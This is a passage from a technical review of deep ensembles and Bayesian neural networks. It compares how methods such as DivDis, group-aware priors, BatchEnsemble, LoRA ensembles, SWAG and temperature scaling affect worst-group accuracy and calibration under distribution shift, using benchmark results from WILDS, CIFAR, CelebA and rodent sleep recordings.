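Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023) found in *FAIR-Ensemble* that ensembling improved accuracy more on the worst classes than on the best. On CIFAR-100, a 50-layer network got 50.7% right on its ten worst classes and 92.4% on its ten best. An ensemble of 20 raised these figures to 58.3% and 93.5%. Average accuracy levelled off after four or five members, but the worst classes kept improving well beyond that. Part of this gain may be chance, because they picked the worst classes by the single baseline network's accuracy, and classes on which one network did unusually badly tend to look better under any other.

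That objection doesn't apply to their test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which few of the blond people are men. The task was to recognise blond hair, and accuracy on the minority group rose from 9.4% to 21.8%, which still left almost four in five of its members misclassified.

Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, found that ensembles often favour the group that was already better off. They trained ensembles of ten models on face photographs and chest X-rays and compared groups by age, gender and race. Ensembling raised accuracy at classifying faces by age by 2.2 points. The gap between men and women in the share of positive cases caught also grew by 1.7 points, because that share rose for men and stayed the same for women. False alarms fell for both. In several other tasks the gap didn't change significantly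 or became smaller.

Both papers attribute their results to disagreement between ensemble members. Schweighofer and colleagues measured disagreement for each group as the ensemble's log-likelihood minus the average log-likelihood of its members, the same measure that separated the two architectures on Shift-MNIST. They then varied the disagreement in a task where models had to tell T-shirts from shirts. Each input was a pair of pictures. One group's inputs repeated the same picture, while the other's showed two different pictures of the same kind of garment, so members could learn to use either picture or both. Ensembling helped the group with two different pictures and made almost no difference to the other. Making the second picture noisier reduced both the disagreement and the benefit.

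Averaging an ensemble's predictions helps a rare group if the members make different errors on it. They did in Ko and colleagues' experiments, where the networks disagreed most on the classes they performed worst on. If all the members apply the same shortcut to a rare group, averaging doesn't help that group, and any rule that refers uncertain cases to a person also misses the group's confident errors.

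Even when ensemble members make different errors, a majority vote can lower a group's recall, the share of its positive cases that the model catches. Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025) show in *OxEnsemble* that this can't happen if, roughly, the members are more likely to be confidently right than confidently wrong on that group. If their errors are independent, the threshold is a recall of 50%. For example, if five such members each catch 60% of a group's positive cases, a majority vote catches 68%. If each catches 40%, the vote catches 32%, so ensembling further lowers recall for a group whose positive cases the members already mostly miss.

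Accuracy on the CelebA minority rose from far below 50%, which seems to contradict this. But deep ensembles average probabilities instead of counting votes, so a few confident members can outweigh several less confident ones, and members trained on the same data don't make independent errors. The single network may also have been unusually poor. Rystrøm and colleagues adjust every member until it reaches a minimum recall for each group, so that they don't have to rely on luck. This requires group labels during training and validation.

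### Training models to disagree

If ordinary training sends every member to the same cue, one response is to reward the members for using different ones. Lee and colleagues do this with a method called DivDis:

1. Train one network with several output layers, called heads, each of which has to fit the labelled training data.
2. Run the heads on unlabelled data from deployment, and penalise each pair for predictions that are statistically dependent.
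3. Collect labels for a few deployment examples on which the heads disagree most, and keep the head that gets the most of them right.

The training loss is

$$\sum_i \mathcal L_{\text{fit}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\ne j} I(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i \text{KL}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

where $f_i$ is a head, $\hat y_i$ is its prediction on deployment data and $I$ is mutual information, which is zero when two predictions are independent. The last term keeps the overall mix of predicted labels close to an expected one, so that a head can't satisfy the penalty by giving every image the same label. Simply rewarding disagreement would not work as well. A head that always gives the opposite answer to another disagrees with it completely but uses exactly the same features.

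On the version of Waterbirds with no mismatched training images, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 34.8% for the ordinary ensemble. Both used the same training labels, but DivDis did better because it also used unlabelled images of birds on mismatched backgrounds, and 16 labels to choose between its two heads. In the same setting, DivDis with four labels beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128.

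The method needs unlabelled data in which the shortcut is not linked to the label. In Lee and colleagues' Waterbirds test, bird and background were unrelated in the unlabelled images, so a head that used the bird would be nearly independent of one that used the background. If bird and background still matched in 95% of the deployment images, two such heads would agree 95% of the time, and the penalty would push at least one of them away from a good solution. The method did less well on CelebA, with a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%. A competing method reached 81.1% when tuned with group labels, but only 40.6% without them.

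DivDis keeps one head and discards the rest, so it isn't an uncertainty estimate as it stands. But Lee and colleagues motivate it by arguing, as a Bayesian might, that one's beliefs should cover all the functions that fit the training data almost equally well. On Waterbirds, two ordinary ensemble members failed to cover these functions, while two heads trained to differ came much closer. If those heads disagreed on a water bird in a forest, that would be a useful warning even before the image was labelled.

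### Group-aware priors

The Bayesian counterpart is to change the prior so that it disfavours the shortcut. Rudner, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the GAP*, start from an ordinary Gaussian prior $p(w)$ and multiply it by a factor that is large for weights that work well on every group:

$$p_{\text{group}}(w)\;\propto\;p(w)\,\exp\!\Big(-\lambda\,E_{(\hat x,\hat y)}\big[\ell(\hat y,\hat x;\,w+\rho\,\epsilon)\big]\Big)$$

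$\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, and the expectation runs over a separate set of examples with group labels, in which rare groups count more heavily. The vector $\epsilon$ is the small change to the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and $\rho$ sets its size. Including $\epsilon$ favours solutions that still work after a small change to the weights, which should help them generalize to new members of a group with few examples.

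Worst-group accuracy rose substantially on all three benchmarks. The third, MultiNLI, asks whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" serve as a shortcut for "contradiction":

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| Group-aware prior, last layer only | 93.2% | 90.2% | 74.3% |
| Group-aware prior, all layers | 93.8% | 90.2% | 77.8% |

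The prior requires someone to know what the shortcut is and to label examples by group. The sets with group labels contained 1,199 images for Waterbirds, 19,867 images for CelebA and 82,462 sentence pairs for MultiNLI. A shortcut that nobody has noticed gets no group label, so the prior doesn't penalise it.

The results also provide little evidence about Bayesian averaging. Rudner and colleagues computed only the MAP solution and left the full posterior to future work, so they had no posterior samples to compare for disagreement. In log form, their prior is an extra loss on the group-labelled examples, and one could train each member of a deep ensemble with the same loss. The improvement comes from the information about groups, which either method could use.

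Some recent work tries to do without the group labels. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes a method that uses the behaviour of a fully trained network to identify the training examples that go against the shortcut, then gives them more weight in a second round of training. On the standard Waterbirds data, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. The starting point is well below the 74.9% that Rudner and colleagues report for ordinary training, so the final accuracies in the two papers aren't directly comparable. The method also wouldn't work on the version of Waterbirds in which every bird matches its background, because no training examples there go against the shortcut.

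## Where disagreement between models comes from and when it disappears

Random starts and local sampling produce different kinds of disagreement between models, and each kind can disappear for its own reasons.

### Spread within a basin and between basins

Suppose someone could draw samples from the exact posterior and sort them by basin $b$. The epistemic term, a mutual information $I$, then splits exactly into two parts:

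$$\underbrace{I(y;w\mid x)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{I(y;b\mid x)}_{\text{between basins}}+\underbrace{I(y;w\mid b,x)}_{\text{within basins}}$$

In a simple hypothetical case, there are two equally probable basins with two networks in each. For one X-ray, the networks in the first basin give pneumonia a probability of 90% and 70%, and those in the second give it 30% and 10%. The total epistemic term is 0.225 nats, of which 0.193 comes from disagreement between the basins and 0.032 from disagreement within them. A SWAG or Laplace approximation fitted in the first basin would predict 80% and give an epistemic term of 0.032 nats. A deep ensemble with one network per basin, each predicting its basin's average, would predict 50% and give 0.193 nats.

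The spread between basins disappears if every training run arrives at the same function, as happened with the straight line and with very easy shortcuts. The spread within a basin shrinks as data accumulate, and a low-compute approximation may also measure it in the wrong part of the network. For example, a Laplace approximation on the last layer uses only the features computed by the earlier layers. If those layers give a strange image the same features as a familiar one, the approximation gives both the same uncertainty.

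### Ensembles of Bayesian networks under real shifts

One can also combine the two kinds of spread by training several Bayesian networks from different starts. Seligmann and colleagues tested this on six datasets from WILDS, a collection in which the shifts come from real applications:

| Dataset | Task | Test data | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellite images | Other countries | ResNet-18 |
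| iWildCam | Identify 182 animal species in camera-trap photographs | New camera locations | ResNet-50 |
| FMoW | Sort satellite images into 62 kinds of building and land use | Other years | DenseNet-121 |
| RxRx1 | Recognise 1,139 genetic treatments from images of cells | New laboratory batches | ResNet-50 |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Comments grouped by the people they mention | DistilBERT |
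| Amazon | Predict star ratings from reviews | New reviewers | DistilBERT |

For each Bayesian method, Seligmann and colleagues compared a single copy with an ensemble of copies. MultiSWAG, for instance, is an ensemble in which every member has its own SWAG distribution. All the networks except the one for PovertyMap were pre-trained. The main scores usually emphasised the groups or classes on which models performed worst.

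On the image classification tasks, ensembles were more accurate and generally better calibrated than single-basin methods. Giving each member its own local spread helped only a little more. On PovertyMap, the deep ensemble's predictions had a correlation of 0.52 with the true values in urban or rural areas, whichever was worse. The best entry on the public leaderboard had 0.53, but the differences between methods were too noisy to be significant.

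Ensembling almost always lowered confidence, as measured by signed calibration error, whether or not confidence was too high to begin with. On iWildCam, Laplace was the best calibrated single-basin method, but an ensemble of Laplace approximations was the most underconfident ensemble. The same effect appears with three classifiers that choose between two classes, if each is always 80% confident, is right 80% of the time, and makes errors independently of the others. Each is perfectly calibrated, but their average is underconfident. It picks the right class 89.6% of the time, while its confidence is 80% when all three agree and 60% when one disagrees, or 70.4% on average, which gives a signed ECE of +0.19.

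Models are usually overconfident under distribution shift, so lowering their confidence tends to reduce expected calibration error (ECE). A lower ECE therefore doesn't by itself show that an ensemble has identified the inputs it is likely to get wrong.

### Accuracy of the posterior as a route to robustness

Seligmann and colleagues compared several methods' predictions on CIFAR-10 with HMC's, using total variation distance (half the summed absolute difference between two predicted distributions). Three single-basin methods came closer to HMC than deep ensembles did, namely SWAG, Monte Carlo dropout and iVON, a newer form of variational inference. An ensemble of iVON models came closest at every level of corruption, and MultiSWAG was almost as close.

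Closeness to the posterior was not enough to make these methods robust to the real shifts. MultiSWAG did well on them, but a single iVON model was hardly better calibrated than an ordinary network on FMoW, lost a lot of accuracy on RxRx1, and did so badly on PovertyMap that Seligmann and colleagues left it out of the comparison. HMC itself was the least accurate method on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, so a method that matched it perfectly would have made the same errors.

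The comparison is imperfect because the WILDS networks were larger and mostly pre-trained, and the HMC chains may have missed parts of the posterior. Still, it gives little reason to expect a closer approximation of the posterior to be more robust. MultiSWAG may do well on both counts simply because it averages over many varied but accurate networks.

### Local spread in large ensembles

Jordahn and colleagues tested whether local spread still helps once an ensemble is large. They trained 30 networks for each of five combinations of dataset and architecture: three for small photographs, one for sentence sentiment and one for molecular energy. They then fitted SWAG, a last-layer Laplace approximation, and a version of Laplace reshaped by a normalizing flow (a flexible transformation) to fit the posterior better, to each network. They also included SWA, which uses SWAG's average weights without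 the spread. They built ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 members from these, drawing 30 random combinations for each size.

The table gives each method's average rank by log-likelihood on familiar test data, where 1 is the best of five:

| Members | Plain | SWA | SWAG | Laplace | Laplace with flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
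| 10 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

Plain networks go from worst to best as the ensemble grows. Jordahn and colleagues ruled out a shortage of posterior samples as the cause, because performance stopped improving at about 200 samples. They also ruled out the equal weighting of ensemble members, because weights chosen on validation data came out almost exactly equal.

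They then shrank the local spread by multiplying its covariance by a factor between 1 and 0.001. In nearly every case, some smaller spread gave a better log-likelihood than the full one. For SWAG on CIFAR-10 with five or ten members, an intermediate value beat both the full spread and no spread. A plausible reason is that they tuned each member's spread separately, which makes each member well calibrated on its own. Averaging such members can produce an underconfident ensemble, as with the three classifiers above. Jordahn and colleagues also suggest that Gaussian approximations are too crude or that the priors are poor.

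The order reversed when the task was to tell familiar inputs from those of another dataset. Ensembles of Bayesian networks were slightly better at this, even with 10 or 20 members, but had a worse log-likelihood on familiar data. But on the molecules, SWA ensembles detected unfamiliar inputs better than SWAG ensembles did. Some of the advantage there must come from moving the centre of each basin's distribution, since SWA has no local spread. These tests measured only detection, so they don't show that Bayesian members predict better on shifted inputs.

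### Members that share most of their weights

Training and storing many networks is expensive, which makes it tempting to share weights between them. BatchEnsemble gives all members one weight matrix $W$ per layer and lets member $i$ rescale its rows and columns:

$$W_i=W\circ r_i s_i^\top$$

Here $\circ$ multiplies matrices entry by entry, and only member $i$ uses the vectors $r_i$ and $s_i$. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four separate networks need 1,048,576 weights, while BatchEnsemble with four members needs 266,240, of which only 1.5% differ between members.

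Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, compared it with a true deep ensemble on CIFAR-10 and on the most severely corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C. All methods used the same 18-layer architecture, and the results are averages over five seeds:

| Method | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted | Accuracy, corrupted | Epistemic term, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.034 | 0.323 | 55.8% | none |
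| BatchEnsemble | 0.032 | 0.308 | 54.7% | 0.008 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.206 | 57.5% | 0.176 |

BatchEnsemble behaved almost like a single network. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, its four members gave nearly identical predictions and had nearly parallel weight vectors, while the members of a deep ensemble clearly differed in both. On the corrupted photographs, the methods with more disagreement were also better calibrated.

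Even so, independent training left a large calibration error. The deep ensemble was almost perfectly calibrated on clean images but had an ECE of 0.206 on corrupted ones. If nearly all of that error is overconfidence, the ensemble was about 78% confident on average but right only 57.5% of the time.

Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, found the opposite for tabular and time-series data, where BatchEnsemble matched deep ensembles. In one test, they predicted Californian house prices after moving the most extreme values of two influential features from the training set to the test set. The typical error rose from about 0.10 to 0.18 for both kinds of ensemble, and to 0.54 for a single network. The average epistemic variance rose from 0.001 to 0.073 for BatchEnsemble and to 0.386 for the deep ensemble. An error of 0.18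 corresponds to a squared error of only 0.03, so both ensembles' disagreement overestimated the error, the deep ensemble's by more.

Blørstad and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks, which reuse the same filters across an image, keep BatchEnsemble's members from differing enough. They concede that this can't explain the result on digits, where the network had no convolutions. Network size may also matter. Their networks had only 32 units per hidden layer, and on their largest dataset about 39% of BatchEnsemble's parameters belonged to individual members. Zamyatin and colleagues point out that earlier favourable results on images came from larger networks trained for longer.

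### One larger network instead of several

Disagreement may be real and still add little that one better network couldn't provide. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this by measuring the uncertainty of a prediction as one minus the sum of its squared probabilities. An ensemble's uncertainty then splits into disagreement and the average uncertainty of its members:

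$$1-\sum_k\bar p_k^2=\underbrace{\sum_k\text{Var}_m(p_{mk})}_{\text{disagreement}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m\Big(1-\sum_k p_{mk}^2\Big)}_{\text{average of single networks}}$$

where $p_{mk}$ is the probability that member $m$ gives to class $k$. For two members that predict $(0.9,0.1)$ and $(0.1,0.9)$, the total of 0.5 consists of 0.32 from disagreement and 0.18 from the members' own uncertainty.

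Abe and colleagues examined ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. The shifted data were newly collected test sets, similar images from other sources, and corrupted images. Disagreement was higher on shifted images, as others had found. But the difference almost disappeared when they compared familiar and shifted images on which the single networks were equally uncertain. Disagreement rose under these shifts mainly because individual networks became less confident, so their confidence alone would have indicated the shifts about as well.

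Abe and colleagues found that ensembles were no more robust than single networks after accounting for performance on familiar data. Across many single networks, accuracy on shifted images has a nearly linear relationship with accuracy on familiar ones, and ensembles fell on the same line. Ensembles also showed no special advantage in log-likelihood, Brier score or a squared version of the calibration error. An ensemble of four 18-layer networks and a single network four times as wide had nearly the same Brier scores on both CIFAR-10 and a newly collected version of it. Both improved on a single small network for largely the same images, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar data and 0.76 on the new version.

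Abe and colleagues' evidence is strong for the shifts they tested, but it doesn't extend to all shifts. In Wimmer and colleagues' test with uncoloured zeros, the ensemble members disagreed strongly although each was confident, so a single network's confidence would not have revealed the uncertainty. Abe and colleagues also acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward, and they still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve predictions.

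Researchers compared ensembles with exact Bayesian inference in a model where it is possible. The exact posterior variance does rise on unfamiliar inputs, even after controlling for noise. They conclude that ensemble members shouldn't be treated as true posterior samples.

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, found a mathematical reason for these results in a simpler kind of model. A random-feature model is like a network with one hidden layer whose hidden weights stay at their random starting values, so that training changes only the output weights. If there are more hidden units than training examples, the model can fit the training data exactly. Dern and colleagues prove that, without weight decay, the average of infinitely many such models equals a single infinitely wide one, $h_\infty$. The variance between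 members is therefore

$$\text{Var}\big[h(x)\big]=E\Big[\big(h(x)-h_\infty(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

This is the expected squared change in the prediction if the model became infinitely wide. The formula contains no term for the distance between $h_\infty$ and the truth, so it misses any bias that a wider model would share. The result holds approximately with a little weight decay, and Dern and colleagues saw a similar though weaker pattern in trained neural networks. But random-feature models can't learn new features, so we can infer little from the theorem about ensemble members that learn different shortcuts.

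If models approach a common limit as they get wider, their disagreement should shrink. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, observed this in two ways. In one, he sorted 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, averaged each group, and measured disagreement between the averages on images of house numbers. As the groups grew, the disagreement collapsed, although regrouping the same 24 networks leaves the overall average prediction unchanged. Averaging hid the disagreement within each group, just as a single average per basin hides the spread within that basin.

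Disagreement also fell when Kirsch made simple digit classifiers wider, while their accuracy stayed about the same. He suspects that a wide network averages many internal parts much as an ensemble averages its members. He recovered some of the lost disagreement by splitting large networks into sub-models, which fits this idea but doesn't prove it. Wider networks were slightly better at separating digits from pictures of clothing, so their uncertainty still ranked inputs well although its overall level had dropped. An uncertainty threshold chosen for small networks could therefore miss unfamiliar inputs when applied to larger networks.

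At larger scale, disagreement between models does not always detect out-of-distribution inputs better than the entropy of a single network. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) found that, for networks trained on ImageNet, disagreement had a 30–40% worse false positive rate on some datasets.

Training large networks to disagree generally doesn't help either. Abe (2023) studied nearly 600 ensembles in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* and found that encouraging diversity often made ensembles of large networks worse, while discouraging it was often harmless. Using larger members helped more, even though they disagreed less. These results needn't conflict with Lee and colleagues' success in training two heads to differ on Waterbirds, because their method depended on unlabelled images without the shortcut.

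### Shared pre-training and language models

Ensemble members that start from the same pre-trained network may stay similar to one another. On both text tasks in WILDS, Seligmann and colleagues found that ensembles of the language model DistilBERT were no more accurate than single copies and almost never better calibrated. Mean-field variational inference on the last layer was the most accurate method, but it was no better calibrated than an ordinary network, and on the Amazon task it was considerably more overconfident.

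Seligmann and colleagues suspect that all the ensemble members began near one another and ended in the same basin of the loss. Short training probably doesn't explain the failure, because they updated the weights nearly as many times on CivilComments (84,000) as on iWildCam (97,000), where ensembling worked. A shared starting point alone doesn't explain it either, because the image networks trained on iWildCam also began from one pre-trained network and at first differed only in their last layers.

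Jordahn and colleagues' sentiment classifier was also a small transformer that read text, but they trained it from scratch, and larger ensembles clearly improved its log-likelihood. This suggests that pre-training matters more than the architecture, although the tasks differed and the test data were familiar. Pre-training also exposes all ensemble members to the same data and any biases in it, and fine-tuning with new random seeds can't undo that.

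Fine-tuning of large language models usually shares even more. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each pre-trained matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction:

$$W=W_0+BA$$

$B$ has only a few columns, and $A$ has the same number of rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the correction has 65,536 trainable parameters, 0.4% as many as the full matrix. Training normally starts with $B=0$, so every member of a LoRA ensemble begins as the same function. Bayesian versions place a distribution on $A$, on $B$ or on both, and treat $W_0$ as certain.

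*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared Bayesian methods with ensembles of ten separately trained corrections, using the Qwen3 family of models. Ordinary fine-tuning often raised accuracy but made the probabilities worse. On questions about radiology images, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 89.2%, while the average log-likelihood fell from −0.778 to −0.980. Bayesian methods improved on ordinary fine-tuning mainly when the training set was small. On a common-sense reasoning task, the results of all methods converged as the training set grew.

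Samplawski and colleagues then added random noise to the radiology images. Accuracy fell sharply for every method. At the highest noise level, ordinary fine-tuned models remained confident in their wrong answers, while a Laplace approximation and three methods that sample the correction were much less confident in theirs. Temperature scaling was competitive with these four, although it uses a single model and only divides its scores by a constant chosen on validation data. Samplawski and colleagues judge that the three sampling methods often outperform deep ensembles and need less training time.

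Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, on elementary science questions from OpenBookQA. They tested it on harder science questions (ARC-Challenge) and on exam questions about health and law. The ECE, in percentage points, was:

| Method | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 9.8 | 22.2 | 34.2 | 35.2 |
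| Checkpoint ensemble | 4.7 | 17.7 | 29.0 | 32.1 |
| Laplace, last layer | 5.4 | 21.3 | 33.5 | 33.6 |
| Laplace, all LoRA layers | 3.5 | 5.5 | 17.6 | 23.9 |
| Variational (BLoB) | 3.8 | 9.6 | 16.4 | 25.3 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 5.7 | 8.1 | 12.9 | 16.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 7.2 | 9.4 | 17.4 | 22.7 |

The checkpoint ensemble averages several snapshots from one training run. It halved the calibration error on familiar questions but reduced it by less than a tenth on law questions. The last-layer Laplace approximation also lost nearly all its benefit under shift, as one would expect if the earlier layers obscure what is unfamiliar about a question. The Laplace result warrants some caution because the method's log-likelihoods on the shifted questions were far better than ordinary LoRA's, which is hard to reconcile with their almost equal calibration errors.

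Bayesian-LoRA, which learns a flexible distribution over both $A$ and $B$, had the lowest error on health and law. Its accuracy on law was still only 37.9%, about the same as ordinary LoRA's 37.4%, so the improvement came from lower confidence rather than better answers. Temperature scaling, which involves no disagreement between models, achieved much of the same reduction. Lin and colleagues didn't include an ensemble of separately trained corrections in this test, so it doesn't show whether independent training runs would have kept more of their benefit than snapshots from a single run.

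## Measured loss of calibration under real and simulated shift

Temperature scaling did well on the health and law questions but helped much less in most other tests on shifted data. Calibration got worse in nearly all of these tests, whatever the method, and the usual error was overconfidence. The size of the loss depended at least as much on the data as on the method.

### Corrupted images and scrambled advertising records

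In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran the comparison that many later studies start from. They tested a single network, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field variational inference, last-layer versions of dropout and variational inference, and a deep ensemble of ten networks. For images, they used a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network on ImageNet, with 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities, for 80 shifted test sets per dataset. They also tested click prediction on Criteo, a dataset of 37 million online advertising records, where they simulated shift by replacing each categorical feature with a random value at a probability they raised in steps.

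The table gives the ECE at the median and at the upper quartile of the shifted test sets:

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Criteo, median | Criteo, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
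| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.116 |
| Variational, all layers | 0.064 | 0.187 | not run | not run | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| Variational, last layer | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.162 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

The ensemble lost the least calibration on both image datasets as the shift grew. Temperature scaling was well calibrated under small shifts. On CIFAR-10, its lower-quartile ECE was 0.022, compared with 0.031 for the ensemble, but its upper-quartile ECE was well above the ensemble's.

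A constant fitted on unshifted data stops working when accuracy at a given score changes. Suppose a two-class model gives some inputs log-odds of 3.3, which is 96% confidence, but is right on only 90% of such inputs in the validation set. The log-odds of 90% are 2.2, so dividing by 1.5 corrects the confidence. If the model is right on only 75% of inputs with the same score after a shift, the correct divisor is 3, but the scaled model still gives 90% confidence. An ensemble's confidence can fall without new labels, because its members may disagree more on the shifted inputs than on the validation set.

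On Criteo, temperature scaling made the network's calibration worse. That can happen if a network is slightly underconfident on validation data, since the fitted constant then raises its confidence everywhere. The ensemble had no advantage in ECE on this dataset either, and dropout did better. The ensemble did have the best log-likelihood, −0.552 at the median, compared with −0.788 for the single network. It was the only one of the seven methods to beat −0.562, the score a model would get by ignoring its inputs and always predicting a 25% chance of a click, since about a quarter of the records are clicks.

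Ovadia and colleagues found that variational inference was the least accurate method on ordinary MNIST test images but had the best Brier score when the digits were heavily rotated or shifted. They had trouble getting it to work on ImageNet and with a recurrent network for text. On newsgroup posts about topics absent from the training data, the last-layer methods gave more confident wrong answers than a single network.

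Ovadia and colleagues also doubled the number of filters in the CIFAR-10 network and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration under medium and heavy corruption. Abe and colleagues' wide network matched an ensemble, but it had four times the width, and they tested it under a much milder shift than heavy noise or blur.

### Sleep recordings from other animals and laboratories

A computer program generated all of those image corruptions. Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) instead used shifts that arise when one laboratory applies its model to another's data, in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*. The task is to label each four-second window of a rodent's brain and muscle activity as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. They trained on 169 day-long recordings from wild-type mice (mice without altered genes)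 and held back 36 recordings from other mice in the same source to test performance on familiar data.

The shifted data consisted of five cohorts, one of which had 28 recordings of mice with narcolepsy. The other four cohorts, including one of mutant mice and one of rats, came from outside laboratories and had four to eight recordings each. These four also differed in one of the three input signals and had labels from two people instead of one, so we can't tell from the results how much each change contributed.

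Sørensen and colleagues applied nine methods to two networks. U-Sleep is purely convolutional, while CNN-GRU adds a recurrent part that carries information from window to window. Variational gradient descent, the one method that is new here, learns the centre of a Gaussian over the weights but keeps its width fixed. The Brier scores below are sums over the three classes, multiplied by 100, so a uniform guess would score 66.7. The ECE is in percentage points, and the shifted figures are averages over the five cohorts.

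| Method | U-Sleep Brier, familiar | U-Sleep Brier, shifted | U-Sleep ECE, shifted | CNN-GRU Brier, familiar | CNN-GRU Brier, shifted | CNN-GRU ECE, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 9.4 | 24.2 | 7.7 | 8.1 | 21.5 | 7.1 |
| Temperature scaling | 9.4 | 23.9 | 7.2 | 8.1 | 21.0 | 7.1 |
| Laplace, last layer | 9.4 | 24.2 | 7.7 | 8.1 | 21.5 | 7.1 |
| SWA | 7.1 | 21.7 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 21.2 | 7.1 |
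| SWAG | 6.9 | 19.8 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 19.5 | 7.0 |
| Variational gradient descent | 9.1 | 25.7 | 8.1 | 7.4 | 18.8 | 7.6 |
| Mean-field variational | 9.9 | 22.6 | 10.0 | 8.5 | 20.2 | 8.2 |
| SGLD | 7.2 | 19.4 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 19.7 | 6.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 7.0 | 16.2 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 18.7 | 6.6 |
| MultiSWA | 6.7 | 16.6 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 20.9 | 7.2 |
| MultiSWAG | 6.6 | 16.5 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 19.3 | 7.2 |

With U-Sleep, the Brier score of a single MAP network rose from 9.4 to 24.2, and that of a ten-member ensemble rose from 7.0 to 16.2. Accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.6% for MAP and from 95.4% to 89.0% for the ensemble. The ensemble degraded less than the single network on both measures, but its Brier score still more than doubled.

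The last-layer Laplace approximation gave the same results as MAP to the precision reported. This is probably because the 3.5 million labelled training windows make the posterior for the few last-layer weights so narrow that all its samples make nearly the same prediction. Temperature scaling barely helped either. The MAP networks had an ECE below 2 points on familiar mice, so there was little miscalibration to correct on the validation set.

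The gains were much smaller with CNN-GRU. The ensemble lowered the Brier score on the shifted cohorts by 2.8 points, compared with 8.0 for U-Sleep. It lowered the ECE by only half a point, and MultiSWAG's ECE was slightly worse than MAP's. Sørensen and colleagues conclude that model averaging generally improves both accuracy and calibration on shifted data with both architectures. For CNN-GRU, that holds for the Brier score and the log-likelihood, which also reflect accuracy, but hardly at all for ECE.

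U-Sleep may have gained more because its results varied more between training runs, and averaging removes that variation. The reported confidence interval for the single U-Sleep network implies that its Brier score on shifted data had a standard deviation of about 5.4 between runs, compared with about 1.8 for CNN-GRU.

Sampling weights around each solution helped a little. SWAG beat SWA on every average over shifted data, and MultiSWAG had the best average rank by log-likelihood across all the datasets and both networks. But the plain ensemble had the best average log-likelihood and Brier score on shifted data for each network, which suggests that most of the benefit came from averaging over basins, as it did on the WILDS datasets.

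Averaging didn't always correct overconfidence, and sometimes it led to underconfidence. The clearest case is mean-field variational inference with U-Sleep, which had an ECE of 7.3 points on familiar mice, compared with 1.7 for MAP. Its accuracy there was 94.4%, so overconfidence could account for at most 5.6 of those points, and the rest must be underconfidence. Its ECE was also higher than MAP's on the shifted cohorts, where lower confidence should have been an advantage. Sørensen and colleagues report that calibration also varied a lot between cohorts, with some methods underconfident on some of them, so an average over the five cohorts hides these differences.

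Spindle, an older sleep-scoring program, combines a convolutional network with a model of how sleep stages follow one another. On the shifted cohorts it was right 88.6% of the time, about as often as the U-Sleep ensemble, but its log-likelihood was lower, at −0.676 compared with −0.299. A model can therefore be accurate after a shift and still give poor probabilities, as Spindle did by assigning a probability close to 1 to almost all its predictions, including wrong ones.

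### Which recordings and windows looked uncertain

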